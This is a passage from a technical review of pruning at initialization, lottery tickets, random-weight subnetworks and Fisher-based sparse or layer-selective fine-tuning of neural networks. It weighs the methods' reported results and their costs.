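$$R = \mathbf{1}^\top |W_L| \cdots |W_2|\,|W_1|\, \mathbf{1}, \qquad s_k = |w_k|\, \frac{\partial R}{\partial |w_k|}$$

SynFlow scores a weight by multiplying the absolute values of the weights along each input-to-output path that includes it, then adding up the products. It deletes the lowest-scoring weights over 100 rounds.

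Suppose a network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. The weights are 0.5 and 2 on the path through the first neuron, and 1 and 0.1 on the path through the second. Removing half the weights by magnitude deletes 0.1 and 0.5, which breaks both paths. SynFlow scores both weights on the first path at 1 and both on the second at 0.1, so it deletes the second path and keeps the first.

SynFlow is closer to magnitude pruning than to the second-order methods, since it uses neither the loss nor its curvature. But in a network with one hidden layer and one output, it ranks first-layer weights the same way as Optimal Brain Damage if all inputs follow the same distribution. SynFlow's score for such a weight is $|w_{ij}|\,|W_i|$, and Gorodkin and colleagues had reduced Optimal Brain Damage's ranking to the same product under that assumption.

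Tanaka and colleagues tested 12 combinations of networks and image datasets. SynFlow consistently did best when less than about 3% of the weights remained, a level at which SNIP and GraSP led to layer collapse.

### What the scores choose

*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) compared the three methods with magnitude pruning after training. The table shows the highest sparsity at which each method still matched the dense network's accuracy.

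| Network | Random, before training | SynFlow | SNIP | Magnitude, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | 20% | 59% | 59% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet | 20% | 79% | 89.3% | 96.5% |

On ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, no method that pruned before training matched the dense network's accuracy except at low sparsities, where random pruning matched it too. Magnitude pruning after training matched it up to 73.8% sparsity on ResNet-20 and 67.2% on ResNet-50.

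Frankle and colleagues then tested whether it mattered which individual weights the methods kept. They randomly shuffled each mask within each layer, which changes which weights survive but not how many. In a separate test, they kept the mask and drew new initial weights. Neither change reduced accuracy for SNIP, GraSP or SynFlow, though both do for magnitude pruning after training. The useful part of these masks was therefore the fraction of weights kept in each layer.

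Magnitude pruning of untrained networks was often competitive, and its accuracy held up in the same two tests. This is because standard initialization gives each layer its own spread of random weights, so ranking all the weights by size mostly determines how much of each layer is pruned. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same spread, magnitude pruning did no better than random pruning.

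They also inverted each ranking, deleting the weights that the method rated most important. Accuracy fell for SNIP and SynFlow, as expected, but did not change for GraSP. This is strong evidence against the proposed explanation for GraSP's results, because the networks did equally well when they kept the weights that supposedly weaken the gradient most.

For SynFlow, shuffling the mask sometimes improved accuracy at very high sparsity. Once SynFlow has deleted some weights on one side of a neuron, fewer paths run through the other side, so the weights there score lower in the next round and tend to be deleted too. At the highest sparsity where magnitude pruning after training still matched the dense ResNet-18, SynFlow had removed 69% of the network's neurons and SNIP 32%. Tanaka and colleagues nevertheless count these tests as support for their theory, which is about balance between layers.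 They suggest using SynFlow to set the proportion of weights kept in each layer when pruning by other scores, which is reasonable but achieves much less than finding a winning ticket.

The scoring methods do not fully explain why pruning before training works poorly. When Frankle and colleagues applied SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning later in training, the choice of individual weights began to matter and accuracy rose, but slowly. Rewinding, which applies a mask from the end of training to earlier weights, succeeds with weights from step 1,000 or 2,000, while magnitude pruning during training did not reach the same accuracy until steps 25,000 to 36,000, depending on the network. A good mask for the early weights therefore exists, but their magnitudes and gradients may not yet contain enough information to find it. Frankle and colleagues could not identify the cause.

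### Subnetworks that need no weight training

In a stronger version of the hypothesis, the weights need no training. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues conjectured that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork as accurate as a trained network with the same number of weights. If each of $S$ subnetworks has a tiny chance $q$ of being accurate enough, the chance that all of them fail is roughly $(1-q)^S$, which approaches zero as the network gets wider. This is an intuition, not a proof, because the formula treats overlapping subnetworks as independent.

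To find such subnetworks, Ramanujan and colleagues introduced an algorithm called edge-popup. It freezes the random weights and gives each one an adjustable score. For each batch of examples, it runs the network with only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, then updates all the scores:

$$s_k \leftarrow s_k - \alpha\, w_k\, g_k$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $g_k$ is the slope for that connection, calculated even when the connection is switched off, so deleted weights can return. SNIP also uses the product $w_k g_k$, but edge-popup keeps its sign and recalculates it at every step.

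In a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights, edge-popup found a subnetwork that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 and matched its accuracy on ImageNet. This is a large advance on Zhou and colleagues' earlier masks for random networks, which reached 65.4% on CIFAR-10. The weights keep their random values, but the search uses gradient descent on labeled images to adjust one score per weight over 100 passes through the data, so it does not reduce the computation needed for training.

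Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, found similar subnetworks for translation. They reused a single layer of random weights, applying a different mask to create each layer of the network. On one German-English benchmark, the network scored 29.45 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Adding pretrained word representations, and therefore some trained weights, raised the score to 34.14, 98% of a small trained Transformer's score.

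### Why such subnetworks must exist

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved the strong version of the hypothesis for fully connected ReLU networks in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). For any target network with $l$ layers and bounded weights, a wide enough random network with $2l$ layers very probably contains a subnetwork whose outputs differ from the target's by at most a chosen $\varepsilon$ on every input of bounded size.

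The proof builds each target weight from a path through a hidden neuron, and the path's weight is the product of two random numbers. With enough hidden neurons, some path will have nearly the right value, and the mask deletes the others. Since ReLU blocks negative signals, each target weight needs one path for positive inputs and another for negative ones. The resulting subnetwork has only a constant factor more weights than the target, but the random network around it must be enormous. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, say it must be wider than the target by a factor of about $d^4 l^2$, where $d$ is the target's width and $l$ its depth. For a target with 5 layers of 100 neurons, this factor is 2.5 billion, leaving out constants and the precision required.

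Pensia and colleagues reduced the factor to about $\log(dl)$, or roughly 6 in the same example, by adding up several random weights instead of searching for a single good one. Suppose that the target weight is 0.38 and the random weights available are

$$0.81,\quad -0.46,\quad 0.23,\quad -0.67,\quad 0.58$$

The closest single number is 0.23, which is off by 0.15, but $0.81 + 0.23 - 0.67 = 0.37$ is off by only 0.01. When connections carry the same input to the same neuron, their weights add up, so keeping those three and deleting the other two gives an effective weight of 0.37.

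A random number between −1 and 1 has a 0.1% chance of landing within 0.001 of a given target, so finding a single match takes about 1,000 numbers. Matching the target with a sum takes far fewer, because $n$ numbers have $2^n$ subsets (1,024 for ten numbers) and the available sums quickly become dense. Pensia and colleagues use a theorem of Lueker's to show that a number of samples proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the target. They also proved that two-layer networks cannot do much better. This makes sense because specifying a number to within 0.001 takes about ten yes-or-no choices, and each mask entry supplies one.

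The proofs show that deleting weights can be as expressive as adjusting them, but they do not give a practical way to find the mask. Choosing the best subset of numbers is NP-hard in general, and Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the best subnetwork for every data distribution. Their result on expressiveness depends on deleting individual weights. Deleting whole neurons from a random two-layer network is only as powerful as training its last layer, and a network pruned this way cannot efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron.

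The proofs also say nothing about whether a sparse subnetwork trains well, which is what the original hypothesis is about.

### Searching for the whole mask

Newer methods treat the mask as something to optimize, rather than calculating a score for each weight once. Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, multiply each frozen random weight by a gate

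$$z_k = \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ \mu_k + \epsilon_k)\big)$$

where $\mu_k$ is adjustable and $\epsilon_k$ is random noise. Gradient descent can adjust $\mu_k$ because the gate can take values between 0 and 1. The noise sometimes reopens a closed gate, so weights are not lost too early. A penalty on the expected number of open gates makes the network sparse, and at the end the method keeps the weights with $\mu_k > 0$.

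This method and edge-popup both found untrained subnetworks of Wide-ResNet50 with 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the gates removed 90.5% of the weights and edge-popup removed only 50%. The gates also found a subnetwork of Swin-T, a vision transformer, with 80% accuracy at 50% sparsity, compared with 87.26% for the trained model. The loss of accuracy is too large to call minimal, as Tsayag and Lindenbaum do. A trained ResNet-20, a far smaller network, reaches about 92% on CIFAR-10.

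Concrete Ticket Search, by Arora and Teuscher, looks for subnetworks to train further. They argue that SNIP and similar methods fail because they score each deletion separately, although weights interact. Hassibi and Stork raised the same objection to Optimal Brain Damage. On an untrained VGG-16, the scores rarely beat simple baselines even on the objectives they were designed for, such as preserving the loss.

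Their method works as follows:

1. Train the dense network briefly, for 7.5 passes through the data in the case of ResNet-20, and freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight an adjustable probability of being kept, starting at the target density.
3. For each batch, draw a random soft mask from these probabilities, with entries between 0 and 1, and run the network with it.
4. Adjust the probabilities to bring the sparse network's predictions closer to the dense network's. While the mask is too dense, also push the probabilities down, with equal force.
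5. Keep the weights with the highest probabilities and train them.

Step 4 compares predictions using the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the sparse network assigns high probability to an answer and the dense network assigns it low probability.

The table compares this search with rewinding. Times include finding and training the subnetwork. For ResNet-50, a prediction counts as correct if the right label is among the network's top three guesses at 99% sparsity, or its top five at 99.9%.

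| Network | Sparsity | Accuracy, search | Accuracy, rewinding | Time, search | Time, rewinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 98.2% | 81.7% | 83.5% | 7.9 min | 78.7 min |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 74.0% | 68.3% | 7.9 min | 95.2 min |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 58.8% | 55.7% | 7.9 min | 108.3 min |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 90% | 66.3% | 71.3% | 20.7 h | 35.2 h |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 99% (top three) | 65.4% | 60.5% | 20.8 h | 59.1 h |
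| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 99.9% (top five) | 24.2% | 6.7% | 20.7 h | 82.6 h |

The search is much faster than rewinding, but it is more accurate only at extreme sparsity, where both methods lose a lot of accuracy. At 99.3% sparsity, its accuracy is 74.0%, which is 18 points below the dense ResNet-20. At 90% sparsity on ResNet-50, a more useful setting, rewinding is 5 points more accurate, even though Arora and Teuscher saved time by deleting more than half the remaining weights in each round of rewinding. They acknowledge that their method cannot match rewinding at the sparsities where rewinding loses no accuracy.

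The search clearly improves on the one-time scores. With 1.44% of ResNet-20's weights left, it reached 80.26% accuracy, compared with 70.18% for SynFlow, 67.73% for SNIP and 62.59% for GraSP. Shuffling its masks within layers lowered accuracy, so its choice of individual weights matters. A version that searched the untrained network also did worse after shuffling or with new initial weights, especially at high sparsity. It is therefore possible to choose specific weights before training, which Frankle and colleagues had left open.

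Arora and Teuscher also tried GraSP's objective in their search. The search found subnetworks with far larger gradients than any other method, but these subnetworks trained poorly. Together with the inversion test, this suggests that a large initial gradient is the wrong goal.

### The practical value of lottery tickets

Even the fast search does not yet shorten training. For ResNet-20, Concrete Ticket Search takes 320 passes through the data in total, and a quicker version takes 180, while training the dense network takes 160. The sparse passes would have to run much faster than dense ones to make up the difference, but Arora and Teuscher did not use software that could exploit the sparsity.

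*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) concludes that lottery tickets have not become a practical method, despite considerable effort, and that it is unclear how much benefit they could bring on modern hardware. It quotes Frankle himself, who said in 2023, "I really don't think people should be working on lottery tickets". He added that the original paper still had lessons for how to do science.

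They still consider the research valuable because it influenced work on pruning, quantization and fine-tuning with few parameters. Some of this credit seems misplaced, because they trace these methods to the intuition that only a few weights are critical, and Optimal Brain Damage was already built on that idea in 1989. The experiments on rewinding and early training are a better argument for the research, since they revealed something new about how networks learn.

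Another way to save computation is to let the mask change during training, which removes the need to find the right one in advance. However, Frankle and colleagues note that one such method, by Evci and others, needed five times the usual amount of training to match pruning after training.

Lottery tickets may be most useful where people already retrain a network many times. *One Loop, Two Gains* (Tscheschner, Veas and Masana, 2026) applied them to active learning, in which a model helps choose which examples humans should label next. After each batch of new labels, the usual procedure retrains the model from its starting weights. The paper's method adds pruning and a short fine-tuning phase to each round, then restores some deleted weights at random before the next round in case they are needed for the new data. On four image datasets, the sparse models matched the accuracy of dense ones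 at sparsities of up to 95%, with almost no extra computation. The pruned models can also reduce the computation needed to search the unlabeled examples, which is a major part of the computation in active learning. But finding the masks adds so little computation only because active learning already involves repeated training, so someone who trains a network once would not get the same saving.

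## Choosing which parameters to fine-tune

Fine-tuning avoids the main difficulty of finding a subnetwork before training, because the starting weights already work and the weights outside the mask are frozen rather than deleted. On some tasks, training 0.5% of a model's weights matches ordinary fine-tuning. Many methods choose these weights with scores borrowed from pruning, where the goal is to estimate the harm from removing a weight. Fine-tuning instead requires an estimate of how much changing the weight would help.

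### Removing a weight and training a weight

Suppose, as in Optimal Brain Damage, that the loss is a parabola in each weight and that the weights do not interact. Moving weight $i$ by $d$ then changes the loss by

$$\Delta L = g_i d + \tfrac{1}{2} h_{ii} d^2$$

Deleting the weight from a trained network costs its Optimal Brain Damage saliency. On a new task, however, the slope $g_i$ is usually not zero, and the weight can move downhill until it reaches the lowest point, at $d = -g_i/h_{ii}$. Substituting this move into the formula gives the gain from training, so the two quantities to compare are

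$$\text{cost of removal} = \frac{h_{ii} w_i^2}{2}, \qquad \text{gain from training} = \frac{g_i^2}{2h_{ii}}$$

The increase in loss from removing a weight depends on the weight's size and the curvature of the loss, while the decrease from training it depends on the slope and the curvature. Higher curvature makes removal raise the loss more. It also makes training lower the loss less, because the weight reaches the minimum after a shorter move.

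Take two weights with the same slope on the new task, and assume for simplicity that each has the same curvature on both tasks.

| Weight | Size | Curvature | Slope | Cost of removal | Best move | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 2 | −0.1 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.005 | −0.4 | 0.08 |

Deleting A does 400 times as much harm as deleting B, but training B lowers the loss four times as much as training A. So B is both the weight to prune first and the better one to train. This fits Subramanian and colleagues' experiment on super weights, in which training a language model's largest weights failed and training random ones worked.

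### Protecting weights with high Fisher values

A network that learns a new task often loses its ability to do an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation to prevent this. The method adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}F_{ii}d_i^2$ for moving weight $i$ by $d_i$, where $F_{ii}$ is the weight's diagonal Fisher value, measured on the old task. Weights with higher Fisher values are therefore held more firmly in place.

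Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the penalty from Bayes' rule. If the data for tasks A and B are independent, then

$$\log p(w \mid A, B) = \log p(B \mid w) + \log p(w \mid A) - \log p(B)$$

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B. Everything the network learned from task A is in the second term, which is too complicated to compute. They approximated it with a normal distribution centered on the weights from task A, with variance $1/F_{ii}$ for each weight. The logarithm of a normal distribution is a parabola, which gives the penalty. A high Fisher value means the data from task A determine the weight precisely.

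In the one-weight model, the penalty adds $\lambda F_{ii}$ to the curvature, so the weight stops at $-g_i/(h_{ii} + \lambda F_{ii})$. Weights that the old task does not depend on can still move freely. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared this Fisher penalty with an equal penalty on every weight, on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. The equal penalty reduced forgetting but left the network unable to learn the second task properly. With the Fisher penalty, the network learned the new task and kept the old one.

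They also trained a single network on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or above. Without the penalty, the total score stayed below 1 out of 10, because the network forgot each game as it learned the next. With the penalty, the network learned several games but still did worse than ten separate networks.

To find out why, they added random noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less harm than equal noise on all weights, so the Fisher diagonal contains useful information. But noise restricted to weights that were completely irrelevant according to the Fisher estimate did as much harm as the concentrated noise, when it should have done none. The estimate evidently misses some important weights, so elastic weight consolidation leaves them unprotected.

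### Training weights with high Fisher values

In *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021) introduce FISH Mask, which trains the weights with the highest Fisher values and freezes the rest. They reason that a small change $d$ to the weights changes the model's output probabilities by about $\tfrac{1}{2} d^\top F d$, so changing a high-Fisher weight has the largest effect on the output. Elastic weight consolidation protects high-Fisher weights instead, because it measures the Fisher diagonal on the old task, while FISH Mask measures it on the new one.

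A large effect is not the same as a large improvement. With true labels, the Fisher diagonal is the square of the average slope plus the variance of the slopes across examples:

$$\hat F_{ii} = \bar g_i^2 + \mathrm{Var}(g_i)$$

In the earlier example with the gradients $(3, 1)$, $(-2, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$, FISH Mask would train the first weight, because its Fisher value is 4.67 and the second's is only 0.67. But the first weight's average slope is zero, so moving it alone gains nothing, while the second's average slope is 0.67.

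The formula also suggests why the method can work anyway. Since $\bar g_i^2$ never exceeds $\hat F_{ii}$, a weight with a low Fisher value cannot have a steep average slope. Excluding such weights is therefore fairly safe at the start of training, though a high value does not guarantee that a weight is useful. Fine-tuning also usually takes short steps and may stop long before a weight reaches the bottom of its parabola. Over short distances the slope matters more than the curvature, so high curvature is less of a drawback than the gain formula implies.

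The procedure has four steps:

1. Add an untrained output layer for the new task to the pretrained model.
2. Estimate the Fisher diagonal from about 1,000 training examples.
3. Select the $k$ weights with the highest values, plus the whole output layer.
4. Train only these weights, keeping the mask fixed throughout.

Sung and colleagues tested this on BERT-Large, a language model with 330 million weights, using GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Diff Pruning learns its mask during training, and BitFit trains only the biases, the constants that a network adds to its weighted sums.

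| Method | Weights trained | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 82.5 |
| FISH Mask | 0.5% | 82.6 |
| Diff Pruning | 0.5% | 81.5 |
| Random mask | 0.5% | 76.8 |
| FISH Mask | 0.08% | 81.3 |
| BitFit | 0.08% | 81.2 |

FISH Mask matched full fine-tuning while training only 0.5% of the weights. But at 0.08%, it was only 0.1 points ahead of BitFit, which doesn't require scoring the weights. Sung and colleagues left out a direct comparison with adapters, small trainable modules inserted into a frozen model, because adapters increase the model's size.

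Estimating the mask from 32 examples was enough for the best results. The average validation score was 82.5 with either true labels or labels sampled from the model. With sampled labels, the slopes average to zero by construction, so the measure used to choose weights contains no information about which way the true labels pull a weight. FISH Mask therefore seems to work by finding sensitive weights, as Sung and colleagues intended, rather than by estimating the gain from training each one.

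A fixed mask works less well when training starts from scratch. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 reached 93.9% accuracy when all its weights were trained. With a fixed mask, it reached 93.0% when 10% of the weights were trained and 78.5% when 0.5% were. Choosing a new mask after every pass through the data raised these figures to 93.9% and 90.5%. These results, like the experiments on pruning at initialization, suggest that which weights matter changes a great deal during training from scratch.

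### Child-Tuning and the cost of using the wrong mask

In *Raise a Child in Large Language Model*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2021) restricted which weights were trained to stop large models from overfitting small datasets. Their method, Child-Tuning, computes the gradient for every weight and sets it to zero outside a "child network". One version draws a new random mask at every step and enlarges the remaining gradients to keep the average update the same. The other calculates the Fisher diagonal on the new task once, before training, and uses a fixed mask to train only the 10% to 30% of weights with the highest Fisher values.

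The table shows average scores on four GLUE tasks over ten random seeds.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | New random mask each step | Fixed Fisher mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.42 | 79.29 | 79.92 |
| XLNet | 77.11 | 78.56 | 79.19 |
| RoBERTa | 83.99 | 83.90 | 84.50 |
| ELECTRA | 77.62 | 83.89 | 86.22 |

The gain of 8.6 points on ELECTRA is probably misleading. Most of it comes from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, where full fine-tuning scored 47.42 and the Fisher mask 70.62. RoBERTa scored 66.10 on that task with full fine-tuning, so some of the ELECTRA runs probably failed altogether. The gains of 0.5 to 2 points on the other three models are a better guide.

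Child-Tuning also helped models on data unlike their training set. After training on 5,000 examples from one collection of sentence pairs, BERT averaged 67.88% on related datasets with full fine-tuning and 69.41% with the Fisher mask.

The most useful experiment for comparing removing weights with training them used the same BERT tasks with different masks. The averages below are calculated from Xu and colleagues' scores on the four tasks.

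| What they trained | Other weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Fisher values | Frozen | 79.8 |
| Fixed random choice | Frozen | 78.6 |
| All weights | | 78.4 |
| Lowest Fisher values | Frozen | 73.1 |
| Highest Fisher values | Set to zero | 44.5 |

Setting the unselected weights to zero lowered the score by 35 points compared with freezing them. The model could not work without these weights, even though they contributed little to learning the task. The other results in the table fit the argument about slopes. Avoiding high-Fisher weights hurt performance substantially, while choosing them was only about one point better than choosing weights at random.

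FISH Mask and Child-Tuning use a curvature estimate also used in pruning, but neither follows from Optimal Brain Surgeon. They do not estimate the effect of deleting a weight or account for how weights interact.

### Rewinding a fine-tuned model

Lottery-ticket methods choose weights by training the whole model first and seeing what changes. Ansell, Ponti and colleagues (2021), in *Composable Sparse Fine-Tuning for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, did this as follows:

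1. Fine-tune all the weights of a pretrained model on the new data.
2. Select the $k$ weights that moved furthest from their pretrained values.
3. Return every weight to its pretrained value.
4. Fine-tune again, updating only the selected weights.

Lottery-ticket sparse fine-tuning is a single round of Frankle and Carbin's method with two changes. It ranks weights by how far they moved instead of by their final size, and it keeps the unselected weights in the network. It does not test the lottery ticket hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about lucky random initializations and this method starts from pretrained weights.

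The distance a weight moved also doesn't fully measure its usefulness. In the quadratic model, undoing a move $d$ from the lowest point raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}h_{ii}d^2$, where $h_{ii}$ is the curvature. Undoing a move of 0.4 with a curvature of 1 raises the loss by 0.08, while a smaller move of 0.2 with a curvature of 9 raises it by 0.18. Ansell and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in practice. When they allowed the output embeddings (the table that turns internal signals into words) to change, the great majority of the weights that moved most were embeddings, and selecting them made the model worse, so they had to freeze that table.

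They used the method to transfer skills between languages. One sparse change teaches the model a language from unlabeled text, and another teaches it a task from English examples. Adding both to the pretrained weights gives a model for the task in the new language:

$$w = w_0 + \phi_{\text{task}} + \phi_{\text{language}}$$

Ten tasks in 35 languages then require 45 training procedures instead of 350. The language changes covered 4.3% of the weights of mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, which equals the number of weights trained in MAD-X, the adapter system used for comparison. On four kinds of tasks and 35 languages, most with little training text, the method consistently did better than MAD-X. Ansell and colleagues attribute part of this to sparsity, because two sparse changes seldom alter the same weight and are therefore less likely to interfere. *DeFTX* (2025) builds on the method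 for the same kind of transfer.

Panda, Isik and colleagues applied the same idea to large language models in *Lottery Ticket Adaptation* (2024). They fine-tune the full model, record which weights changed most, reset the model to its original weights, and then train only the recorded ones. They reported better performance than with full fine-tuning or LoRA on tasks including instruction following, mathematics and summarization, and the models kept more of this performance when later trained on another task. Full fine-tuning on the second task can overwrite any weight that the first task relied on, while training with a sparse mask leaves most of them unchanged. But the mask doesn't protect weights that both tasks need, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that similar tasks depended on similar weights throughout their network.

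### Largest weights after simplification

In *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025), Liu, Pang and colleagues approximate each weight matrix with a low-rank matrix that keeps only its strongest patterns, then train the weights that have the largest magnitude in the approximation. Like Subramanian and colleagues, they found that ordinary magnitude was a poor way to choose weights for fine-tuning. Magnitude became effective when they measured it in the approximation. The method is closer to magnitude pruning than to Optimal Brain Surgeon or the lottery ticket hypothesis, because it doesn't estimate curvature or rewind a trained network.

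### Choosing whole layers

Scoring billions of individual weights is awkward, and many practitioners do not train the original weights at all. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is fine-tuned by training only two thin matrices of width 8 (the rank) added to it, there are 65,536 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. The choice is then which layers should receive these thin matrices.

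Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, start from the average Fisher diagonal of each layer on the new task. To avoid computing gradients, they replace it with the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output. Layers that change their input more tend to have higher Fisher values. The rank correlation between similarity and Fisher value was between −0.76 and −0.91 on four models and two tasks. One pass over 100 examples is enough to compute the similarities, and they then place LoRA matrices only in layers with a similarity below 0.85.

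Pang and colleagues also prove that a layer's Fisher value is at least a constant times one minus its similarity. The constant depends on the layer, so the theorem does not guarantee that the two rankings agree, and the measured correlations are better evidence of whether they do.

They trained the models on mathematics, then tested them on both mathematics and commonsense reasoning to see how much general ability the models had lost. The table gives average accuracy on each, in that order. EWC-LoRA combines LoRA in every layer with elastic weight consolidation.

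| Model | Before training | LoRA in all layers | EWC-LoRA | LoRA in selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.6 / 33.4 | 51.8 / 25.8 | 51.9 / 27.5 | 52.2 / 31.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.0 / 59.1 | 65.8 / 43.8 | 65.2 / 50.9 | 66.9 / 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.3 / 32.0 | 64.0 / 25.4 | 62.5 / 29.1 | 64.8 / 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.1 / 64.4 | 55.4 / 37.0 | 55.1 / 39.9 | 56.2 / 46.2 |

Selecting layers improved scores slightly in mathematics and a lot in commonsense reasoning. Part of the benefit comes from adapting fewer layers. With the same number of layers chosen at random, the smallest model scored 27.1% on commonsense reasoning, 1.3 points above ordinary LoRA, compared with a gain of 6 points with the method's selected layers.

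The commonsense scores are a doubtful measure of forgetting, though. On one of the three tests, Social IQA, Llama-3-8B scored 18.5% after ordinary LoRA training, while guessing among the three options would score about 33%. The same model's average rose from 32.0% to 61.7% after ordinary LoRA training on computer code, which is unlikely to teach common sense. The scores probably depend partly on whether the model still gives its answer in the expected form.

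It is also unclear why the selected layers should be safe to change. Pang and colleagues measure sensitivity only on the new task, whereas elastic weight consolidation protects the weights that matter for the old one. PiSSA, which starts LoRA's matrices from the strongest patterns in the pretrained weights, performed about as well without layer selection as LoRA did in selected layers. Applied to every layer of Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 66.2% on mathematics and 59.0% on commonsense reasoning. Combining PiSSA with layer selection raised the scores to 67.6% and 64.7%.

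*FLoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) selects layers on almost the opposite grounds. It first trains LoRA-style additions in every layer, with several alternative $B$ matrices per layer that a small network combines for each token. It then estimates which of the original weights the model could now do without. It keeps the additions in layers where many original weights are expendable, on the theory that the model's output must depend heavily on the additions there.

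This step follows directly from Optimal Brain Damage. FLoE expands the loss around a mask of all ones, drops the slope because training has converged, and replaces the Hessian with the Fisher diagonal. The slope for a single weight's mask entry is $w_i g_i$, so its mean square is $w_i^2 \hat F_{ii}$, twice the pruning saliency. In practice FLoE masks whole attention heads and neurons, then adjusts the masks to reproduce each layer's original output, much as layer-wise pruning does.

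On LLaMA2-7B, FLoE scored 46.48% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with additions in 8 of the 32 layers. LoRA in every layer scored 45.88%, and full fine-tuning 49.91%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, FLoE scored 20.09%, LoRA 13.72% and full fine-tuning 25.69%. These results somewhat overstate FLoE's performance because they use the best number of layers for each test. Its layer ranking also adds less than the comparison with LoRA suggests. With 16 layers, FLoE's choice scored 45.61% on MMLU and a random choice 45.58%. With 20 layers, the random choice scored 48.17% on medical questions and FLoE's choice 47.75%.

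Both methods use Fisher information, but one adapts the most sensitive layers and the other adapts the layers with the most expendable weights. Both beat LoRA applied to every layer, which suggests that adapting fewer layers often helps but gives little reason to trust either explanation of which layers matter. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) instead chose layers by position, applying LoRA only to the last few of TinyLlama's 22 layers. This cut the number of trained weights by 78% and still reached the same training loss as LoRA in every layer. The paper deliberately overfitted the model to reduce repetition in generated text, so the result may not carry over to learning new skills.

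### What a sparse mask saves

Training only 0.5% of a model's weights still takes most of the computation of training them all. The model runs in full on every example, and to reach selected weights in early layers, training must send gradients back through all the layers after them. Training can skip only the calculation of gradients for the frozen weights themselves, which is about a third of the arithmetic in a large matrix multiplication layer. If the selected weights are scattered, this saving disappears too, because standard software computes the gradient for the whole matrix and then discards most of it.

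How much memory is saved by fine-tuning only some of the weights depends on the implementation. For a model with 7 billion weights, the weights and their gradients take 14 gigabytes each at two bytes per number, and Adam's two running averages take another 56 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A program that stores these averages for only a selected 0.5% of the weights needs about 0.3 gigabytes for them, plus a little for the positions of those weights. Child-Tuning's published algorithm doesn't save this memory, because it multiplies the gradient by the mask and then passes the full-length result to Adam.

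Finding the mask also takes time and memory. The lottery-ticket methods train twice, and the first round is full fine-tuning, so their peak memory is no lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning. Ansell and colleagues shortened the first round to 3 passes through the data for most tasks, compared with 10 in the second. FISH Mask needs only gradients from a sample of examples, and computing them took about 12 minutes for BERT-Large in Li and colleagues' experiments.

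LoRA has an advantage because its trainable weights form small dense matrices. It needs no gradients for the frozen weights and stores Adam's averages only for the added ones. In Pang and colleagues' tests, choosing fewer layers reduced peak memory by a further 4% to 14% and training time by 10% to 30%. Their Fisher scores tended to be highest in the first and last layers, so backpropagation still has to run through most of the network. It could stop much earlier if only the last layers were trained.

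FLoE reports larger time savings, up to 64% on a dataset of programming tasks. However, its total includes only the two minutes of layer selection and the final training run, not the earlier run of about 5.6 hours that trains additions in every layer. Including that run cuts the saving on the programming dataset to about 19%. On each of the other three datasets, it makes the procedure slower than training all layers, although reusing the run for several datasets could reduce the time per dataset.

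The clearest savings from a sparse mask are in storage and communication. A fine-tuned copy of BERT-Large takes about 1.3 gigabytes, while a list of 0.5% of its weights and their positions takes about 13 megabytes. Someone who maintains hundreds of specialized versions of a model can store one base model and a small file for each version. Because every changed weight needs a position as well as a value, the saving disappears if the mask covers half the weights. Sung and colleagues used FISH Mask to train one network on two machines that exchange only the selected weights. After each machine had sent the equivalent of two full copies of the model, training 10% of the weights came close to the accuracy of ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Exchanging all the weights did much worse with the same amount of communication.

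## Sparse updates in reinforcement learning and the test against random masks

Reinforcement learning can leave most of a language model's weights unchanged even when no mask restricts which weights are trained. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models from before and after this stage and reported that only 5% to 30% of the weights had changed. Later experiments with random masks make it doubtful that these weights are special enough to be worth finding in advance and training alone.

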